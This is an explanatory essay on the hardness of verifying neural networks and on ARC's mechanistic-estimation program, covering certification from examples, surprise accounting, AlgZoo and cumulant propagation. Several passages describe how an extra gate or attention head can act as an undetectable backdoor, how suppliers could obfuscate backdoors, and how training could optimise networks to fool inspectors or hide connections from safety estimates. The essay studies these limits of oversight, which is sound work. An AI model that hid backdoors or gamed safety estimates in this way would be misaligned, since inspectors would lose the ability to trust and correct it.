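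A complete record of training is not enough, because the explanation must also be quick to use. ARC cites AlphaZero, a network that learned board games without a training set. The rules of the games, the training program and a random seed determine all its weights. This description is short, but a checker could confirm it only by repeating the training.

A more useful record would be a short digest of the training run that makes the model's properties easy to compute. Aaronson describes a possible obstacle, based on RSA encryption. Let x be a very long number that stands for the training data and random choices, and let the "trained model" be the remainder when bˣ is divided by N, the product of two large primes p and q. The digest is the remainder when x is divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). Anyone who has it can quickly calculate the remainder when cˣ is divided by N, for any other suitable c.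 If N = 15 and x = 1,003, then (p − 1)(q − 1) is 8 and the digest is 3, and both 2³ and 2¹⁰⁰³ leave a remainder of 8 when divided by 15. The digest is short, but nobody knows how to calculate it without finding p and q. If real training worked like this, watching every step would not be enough to produce a short explanation.

The circuits that interpretability researchers look for can also be hard to find. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) prove that many versions of the search are intractable for multi-layer perceptrons, and that many remain intractable even if an approximate answer is enough. They also identify more modest versions that are tractable.

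Even a very simple explanation can be hard to check. Suppose a network computes a logical formula, and the proposed explanation is a circuit that always returns 0. The circuit is faithful on every input exactly when no input makes the formula true, so checking it is as hard as proving that a formula has no solution. Finding the smallest faithful circuit also requires a search over subsets of components, and each subset may need a similar check. The greedy method of Hadad and colleagues avoids most of this search but still requires the checks.

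### Certifying from examples

Another approach is to certify a network from a well-chosen set of tests, without examining its internals. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) show that this can fail badly in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*. They define a certificate as a set of inputs with their correct outputs. It is valid if every function in a chosen class that is correct on those inputs is also correct on all others.

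The size of the certificate depends on the class. Suppose the correct function on three bits always returns 0. If the only alternative always returns 1, one test is enough. Now add eight alternatives, each returning 1 on a different input and 0 on the other seven. Each test rules out only one of these, so the certificate must contain all eight inputs.

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis prove that a tiny increase in a model's size can have this effect. Their main theorem is about circuits of threshold gates, which add up weighted inputs and check whether the total reaches a limit. Let f be any function that such a circuit can compute with s gates in at most d layers, where d is at least 2. If the class also includes circuits with one more gate and the same depth, then

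certificate size ≥ 2ᵗ for every t from 1 to n,

where n is the number of input bits. Setting t = n means that the certificate must contain every possible input.

The extra gate works like a backdoor, overriding the circuit's answer when one particular pattern appears in t of the input bits. Each of the 2ᵗ possible patterns gives a different faulty circuit, and no test can expose more than one of them. The same bound holds for a type of transformer that gives equal attention to all the tokens tied for the highest score. In that transformer, the backdoor requires one extra attention head and six more numbers in the residual stream.

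A certificate of polynomial size exists if we allow mistakes on a fixed share of all inputs. But with 100-bit inputs, an error rate of 1% allows about 10²⁸ wrong answers. If the number of mistakes may grow only polynomially with n, the certificate must again be exponentially large.

The faulty circuits in the proof are artificial, so Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also looked for errors in trained models. They trained small transformers to judge whether a proposed sum of two binary numbers was correct. Every model made no errors on two checks, each of which used up to 20,000 pairs of numbers and included, for each pair, the correct sum and every version of it with one wrong bit. The table shows the results on new pairs.

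| Bits in each number | Models with errors | Median number of errors in those models |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 of 150 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 of 150 | 5 |
| 12 | 44 of 150 | 15.5 |

The ten faulty models for 10-bit numbers all made different mistakes. Ten well-chosen tests would expose them all, but random testing would require 3,010,601 tests, about 96% of the test set, for a 95% chance of doing so. Ordinary training can therefore produce rare, scattered errors without any attacker. But most of the models made no errors on the test set, and 44 faulty models are far fewer than the exponential number in the theorem.

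The theorem does not apply to proofs that use the weights. An analyst who can read the weights might notice the extra gate, which no small set of tests can rule out. This is a strong reason to look inside networks, provided nobody has obfuscated them.

### Worst cases and the networks people train

A hardness result rules out a fast method that works on every network, but trained networks may be easier than the worst case. Verification is NP-hard, yet the best verifiers solve most competition problems. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce an error, and this process may seldom produce a network that encodes a hard logical puzzle. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis leave open whether such biases in training make certification easier. No general theorem shows that they do, and success on small benchmark networks is weak evidence about large language models.

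Unless P = NP, no verifier can be sound, always finish quickly and decide every claim about every network. So a verifier that always finishes quickly has to leave some claims undecided, accept some errors, or work only on a restricted kind of network.

This matters most when someone has a reason to make a network hard to analyze. A supplier could obfuscate a backdoor, and an inspector who had only the weights might have no feasible way to find it. ARC worries that training could have a similar effect without a malicious supplier, because optimizing the weights to look good to people may end up optimizing them to fool people. If so, we can't assume that a trained network is easy to analyze.

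An inspector could instead reject any network that its developer submits without a certificate. The developer, who can record the training run and change the design, would then have to find the certificate, and the inspector would only have to check it. This rule would also exclude safe networks whose developers could not find a certificate, and today it would exclude every large language model.

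## Is there a useful standard weaker than proof?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) supported the work on compact proofs, but it expects provable guarantees to be unworkable for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives two reasons. A proof has to assume the worst about every interaction between a network's parts, including those that have nothing to do with the behaviour being proved. Proving that something lacks structure is also hard. For example, nobody has proved that zeros make up a tenth of the digits of π, although there is no known reason to doubt it.

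ARC instead assumes that there is no structure until somebody points it out. This gives a best guess rather than a bound, and new information can change it. ARC now calls such guesses mechanistic estimates. For the network that finds the largest of four numbers, ARC approximated the error terms that the proofs had to bound, and its estimate was much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were.

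### Presuming independence

The basic step is to multiply probabilities. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, consider two events A and B whose probabilities we know, when we know nothing about how they are related. They propose the estimate

P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B),

which we should revise if we find a connection.

Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three conditions hold at once, and each holds on one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. The Alignment Research Center points out that measuring that probability directly would take about 10¹⁸ random inputs, while measuring the three separate probabilities would take about three million.

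The presumption of independence can also fail badly. In network A, which computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), each unit is active half the time if x is equally likely to be positive or negative. The presumption gives ½ × ½ = ¼ for the probability that both are active, but they are never active together. Once we notice that the units receive the same number with opposite signs, the estimate falls to 0.

Christiano and colleagues give a similar example from number theory. Only one pair of neighbouring whole numbers, 2 and 3, are both prime, because one of any two neighbours is even. An estimate based only on how common primes are, about one in 12.7 up to a million, gives about 6,200 such pairs in that range. The same method works much better for x and x + 2, where all the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%.

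The method also gives a probability of 1 that infinitely many pairs of consecutive whole numbers are both prime, even though one number in each pair is even. Its probabilities therefore don't account for the chance that somebody has overlooked a connection. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a program for weighing such arguments should have, and they know of no program with all six. They also expect valid arguments to sometimes make an estimate worse.

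### Surprise accounting

Gross and colleagues did not propose a single score that combines a proof's length with the tightness of its bound. ARC's surprise accounting does this for estimates by measuring both parts in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so guessing a coin toss correctly has a surprise of 1 bit. The first term counts how often the explanation relied on something that might have turned out differently. The second term measures how unlikely the behaviour still is given the explanation.

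The Alignment Research Center illustrates this with a logic circuit that has eight true-or-false inputs and always outputs "true". The inputs have 256 possible combinations, and without an explanation, each one seems equally likely to produce "true" or "false".

| Explanation | Its own surprise | Remaining surprise | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
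| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| One half is the exact negation of the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate with random inputs outputs "true" three quarters of the time, which leaves 256 × log₂(4/3) ≈ 106.25 bits of surprise. The last explanation amounts to a proof, because "X or not X" is always true. The two before it are not proofs, but they still reduce the surprise.

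ARC considers a network fully understood if the total surprise is no greater than the amount of optimization used to select the network, with both measured in bits. By this standard, a lookup table can be a good explanation of a network that has memorised facts, as long as no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

### The matching sampling principle

For practical purposes, ARC uses a simpler test, which is whether an estimate is at least as good as one from random sampling. The matching sampling principle is its conjecture that this is always possible. For every architecture, there should be an estimator that receives the weights, some advice about their structure and a tolerance ε. For every setting of the weights, some advice of at most proportional length should let the estimator meet three conditions:

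- It takes no longer than a fixed multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times.
- Its mean squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output.
- It is mechanistic.

Averaging the outputs for 1/ε² random inputs would meet the first two conditions. ARC requires the estimator to handle randomly chosen questions about the network, and averages the error over them, so that the advice can't just contain the answer.

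The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its main rule is never to assume that untested behaviour resembles tested behaviour. Suppose the default estimate of a network's average output is 0, and the network returns 1 on each of 100 random n-bit inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. ARC says a mechanistic estimator should instead return 100/2ⁿ, because it has learned about only those 100 inputs. If the network does always return 1, ARC believes that short advice could explain why. Without that advice, the estimate would be close to 0 for large n, even though the true average is 1.

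### A network with ten weights

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. The networks in one family read a list of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second-largest. The smallest network that ARC describes reads only two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so it has to report the position of the smaller one.

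This network has ten weights. After a rescaling that leaves its outputs unchanged, its first step computes

p = ReLU(x₀) and q = ReLU(−x₀),

which are the same two units as in network A. The second step computes

p′ = ReLU(x₁ − ap + bq) and q′ = ReLU(−x₁ + cp − dq),

where a and d are positive and at most 1, and b and c are at least 1. The network then chooses x₁ as the smaller number if Δ = βq′ − αp′ is positive, and x₀ if it is negative. Both α and β are positive.

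If x₀ is positive, then p = x₀ and q = 0, which leaves three cases:

- If x₁ > cx₀, only p′ is active and Δ = −α(x₁ − ax₀). This is negative, so the network correctly chooses x₀.
- If x₁ < ax₀, only q′ is active and Δ = β(cx₀ − x₁). This is positive, so the network correctly chooses x₁.
- If x₁ lies between ax₀ and cx₀, both are active and Δ = (αa + βc)x₀ − (α + β)x₁.

A negative x₀ leads to three similar cases. The network can therefore make mistakes only when p′ and q′ are both active. It would make none in that case if the two coefficients, αa + βc and α + β, were equal. Training made them equal to within about 1 part in 2¹¹ (2,048), and did the same for the corresponding pair when x₀ is negative.

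We can now calculate the error rate by treating each input as a point in a plane. The network's answer should change along the line x₀ = x₁, but it changes along a slightly tilted line instead. The network is wrong in the two thin wedges between these lines, one on each side of the origin. Each wedge has an angle of about 1/4,096 of a radian, so together they cover 1/2,048 of a radian out of a full circle of 2π. The inputs come from a standard bell curve, which makes every direction equally likely, and the error rate is therefore about

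1/(2π × 2,048) ≈ 1/13,000.

This is very close to the measured rate. The calculation takes a few operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of inputs. It also shows that setting a, b, c and d to exactly 1 removes all the network's errors.

ARC counts 40 bits of surprise:

- 14 bits for checking the signs of all ten weights and whether each of a, b, c and d is above or below 1.
- 4 bits for checking which coefficient is larger in each of the four cases where only one unit is active.
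- 22 bits for the two pairs of nearly equal coefficients, at 11 bits each.

The 4 bits seem unnecessary, because those comparisons follow from the first set of checks. For example, when only p′ is active and x₀ is positive, the coefficients are αa and α, so the second is larger whenever a is below 1. The total could therefore be 36 bits. ARC says that 40 bits plausibly matches the optimization done by training, which probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal, and concludes that it fully understands the network. But nobody has measured how much optimization training did.

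For such a small network, the estimate is close to a proof. The argument splits the inputs by which ReLUs are active, as a verifier does, and would give the exact error rate if the arithmetic were exact. The number of cases can grow exponentially with depth, so ARC would not accept this method as an explanation of a much deeper network.

### From 32 weights to 432

The next network takes three numbers as input, has 32 weights, and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases and got an estimate about as efficient as sampling. ARC says that it "more-or-less" fully understands this network, but is less sure than it is about the first.

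The third network has 432 weights, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. It has too many cases to check one by one, so ARC looked for readable features. Two of the 16 hidden units, m and s, keep track of the largest number so far. When a new number x arrives, they approximately compute

m′ = m + s and s′ = ReLU(x − m − s).

Starting from zero, the inputs 1, 4 and 2 give s the values 1, 3 and 0, and m + s the values 1, 4 and 4. Three more units compare the latest number with similar maximums, two of which leave out one recent input. ARC used this idea to build by hand a network that is right 99% of the time.

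Most of the other 11 units have dense connections and are harder to interpret. ARC could not match most of the trained network's units to those in its handmade network, and it did not account for the errors in its approximations. Its description of five units is informative but does not give a good estimate of how often the network is right.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. Readers have since worked out more of the network's behaviour, but nobody seems to have met the challenge. In June 2026, ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* still described good estimates for trained networks as difficult "even for tiny models". GPT-2 small has almost 300,000 times as many weights as the network in ARC's original challenge.

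### Cumulant propagation

ARC has made more progress with networks that have random weights. Its main method, cumulant propagation, calculates a summary of each layer's activations from the summary for the previous layer, without running the network on any input.

The summaries are cumulants. The first-order cumulants are averages, and the second-order ones are variances and covariances, which measure how values vary together. Higher-order cumulants measure how far the activations depart from a bell curve, for which they are all zero. Multiplying by a weight matrix changes the cumulants in a simple way that can be computed exactly. Nonlinear functions such as ReLU require an approximation, because the method tracks cumulants only up to a chosen order K.

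A small example shows where the error comes from. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent numbers from a standard bell curve, and let a unit compute

ReLU(ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂)).

The difference inside the outer ReLU has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.826. If it followed a bell curve, the unit's average output would be 0.399 × 0.826 ≈ 0.329. The true average is about 0.282 because the difference is exactly 0 a quarter of the time. A sum of hundreds of such inputs comes much closer to a bell curve, and higher cumulants can correct some of the remaining error. The method therefore works best in wide networks.

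In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) compare sampling with cumulant propagation for multi-layer perceptrons with n units per layer and a fixed number of layers. Sampling needs on the order of n²/ε² operations for a mean squared error of order ε². Their best version of cumulant propagation needs only n/ε², as long as ε² is no larger than the order of 1/n². They prove this for polynomial activation functions, with the error averaged over random weights.

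In experiments with ReLU networks 256 units wide, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling when K was 4. These comparisons are based on the number of arithmetic operations, and the current code often takes longer to run than sampling.

Cumulant propagation is particularly good at estimating the probability of rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU in a four-layer network with a test of whether its input exceeds 3, and estimated how often the test succeeds. Drawing about 5,700 samples is useless for events much rarer than 1 in 5,700. Cumulant propagation had an error of under 30% for events 100 times rarer than that, using a similar amount of computation.

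*Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates that compete with sampling on several other random problems, such as counting the solutions of random logical formulas, but none of these problems involves anything learned.

### Deeper networks and trained networks

Depth is a problem even in networks with random weights. ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd ran a contest to estimate the average outputs of such networks. The warm-up round began with 8 layers of 256 units, and Phase 1 used 32 layers of the same width. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods in Phase 1 were mostly variations of sampling. The organisers then switched to 16 layers of 1,024 units to make cumulant methods more competitive. Entries closed on 17 October 2026, but no final results seem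 to have appeared.

*A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a contestant's survey of the published entries, reports that the advantage of tracking cumulants up to the third order fell from a factor of 46 at 4 layers to 1.3 at 32. It attributes the decline to small errors that each layer adds to the estimated averages and that later layers do not shrink. Some teams had more success combining analytic estimates with sampling. One team used an analytic estimate of a middle layer to reduce the noise in its samples, which improved its result by a factor of about 2.4.

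Training causes a different problem, because it can make particular high-order cumulants important. Suppose a network computes three values, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the third is the product of the first two. Any two of them are independent, so an estimator that tracks only averages and covariances would miss the connection and put the probability that all three equal 1 at ⅛, when it is actually ¼. The connection appears only in the third-order cumulant. With many more values, such patterns could involve cumulants of orders far too high to track in full.

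The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the problem to a proof by induction. The base case is the random weights that every network starts with. For the inductive step, ARC hopes to find advice about which high-order cumulants matter and to update that advice after each step of training, but it does not yet have a method for this. In late 2025, it reported substantial but incomplete progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the output weights.

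### Estimates and proofs

The catastrophe that requires three one-in-a-million conditions shows the tradeoff between the two standards. It can't be more likely than any one of its conditions, so without further information the best upper bound we can prove on its probability is 10⁻⁶. This bound is true but a trillion times too high if the conditions are independent, and exact if they always occur together. In the second case, the estimate of 10⁻¹⁸, which assumes independence, is a trillion times too low, and we couldn't detect the error from the calculation.

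Sampling has error limits that hold for any network. The theorem of Wu and colleagues covers only the average error over random weights, and a trained network is not typical of networks with random weights. In an account of ARC's work, one of its researchers acknowledges that an estimator that presumes independence "could have terrible performance", but argues that if the presumption is false, somebody could give the estimator a better argument. This helps only if somebody finds that argument before relying on the estimate.

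ARC's estimates are also not certificates. The advice could be as long as the network and as hard for a person to read, and ARC does not require that the estimator can check it. ARC suggests that a version with checkable advice would have to allow the estimator more time, by a factor equal to the number of weights, which is 124 million for GPT-2 small. Without a check, users have to trust the person or program that produced the advice. ARC accepts that its approach is "perhaps not" interpretability.

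The best argument for proofs is the one Gross makes, that a bad explanation cannot produce a good bound if the method is sound. An estimate lacks this protection, because a supplier could keep it low by not mentioning that the three conditions are connected. Training could have the same effect without a dishonest supplier. ARC hopes eventually to train models to have a low estimated probability of catastrophe, which would reward any change that lowers the estimate, including one that hides a connection. ARC plans to watch for new structure during training, but has not shown that it can find all the structure that matters.

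A proof protects against this kind of manipulation only for the claim it states. That claim can still be the wrong one, as with the empty circuit that was provably faithful, or it can be about a different network from the one in use.

The two standards can work together. One of the six properties that Christiano and colleagues want is "respect for proofs", which means that an estimate should stay within any proved limits. A developer could then prove what is feasible and estimate the rest. An estimate that is only usually right could help developers find rare failures in their own models that sampling would miss. Inspectors who do not trust a supplier have more reason to insist on the proved limit, even if it is a trillion times too high.
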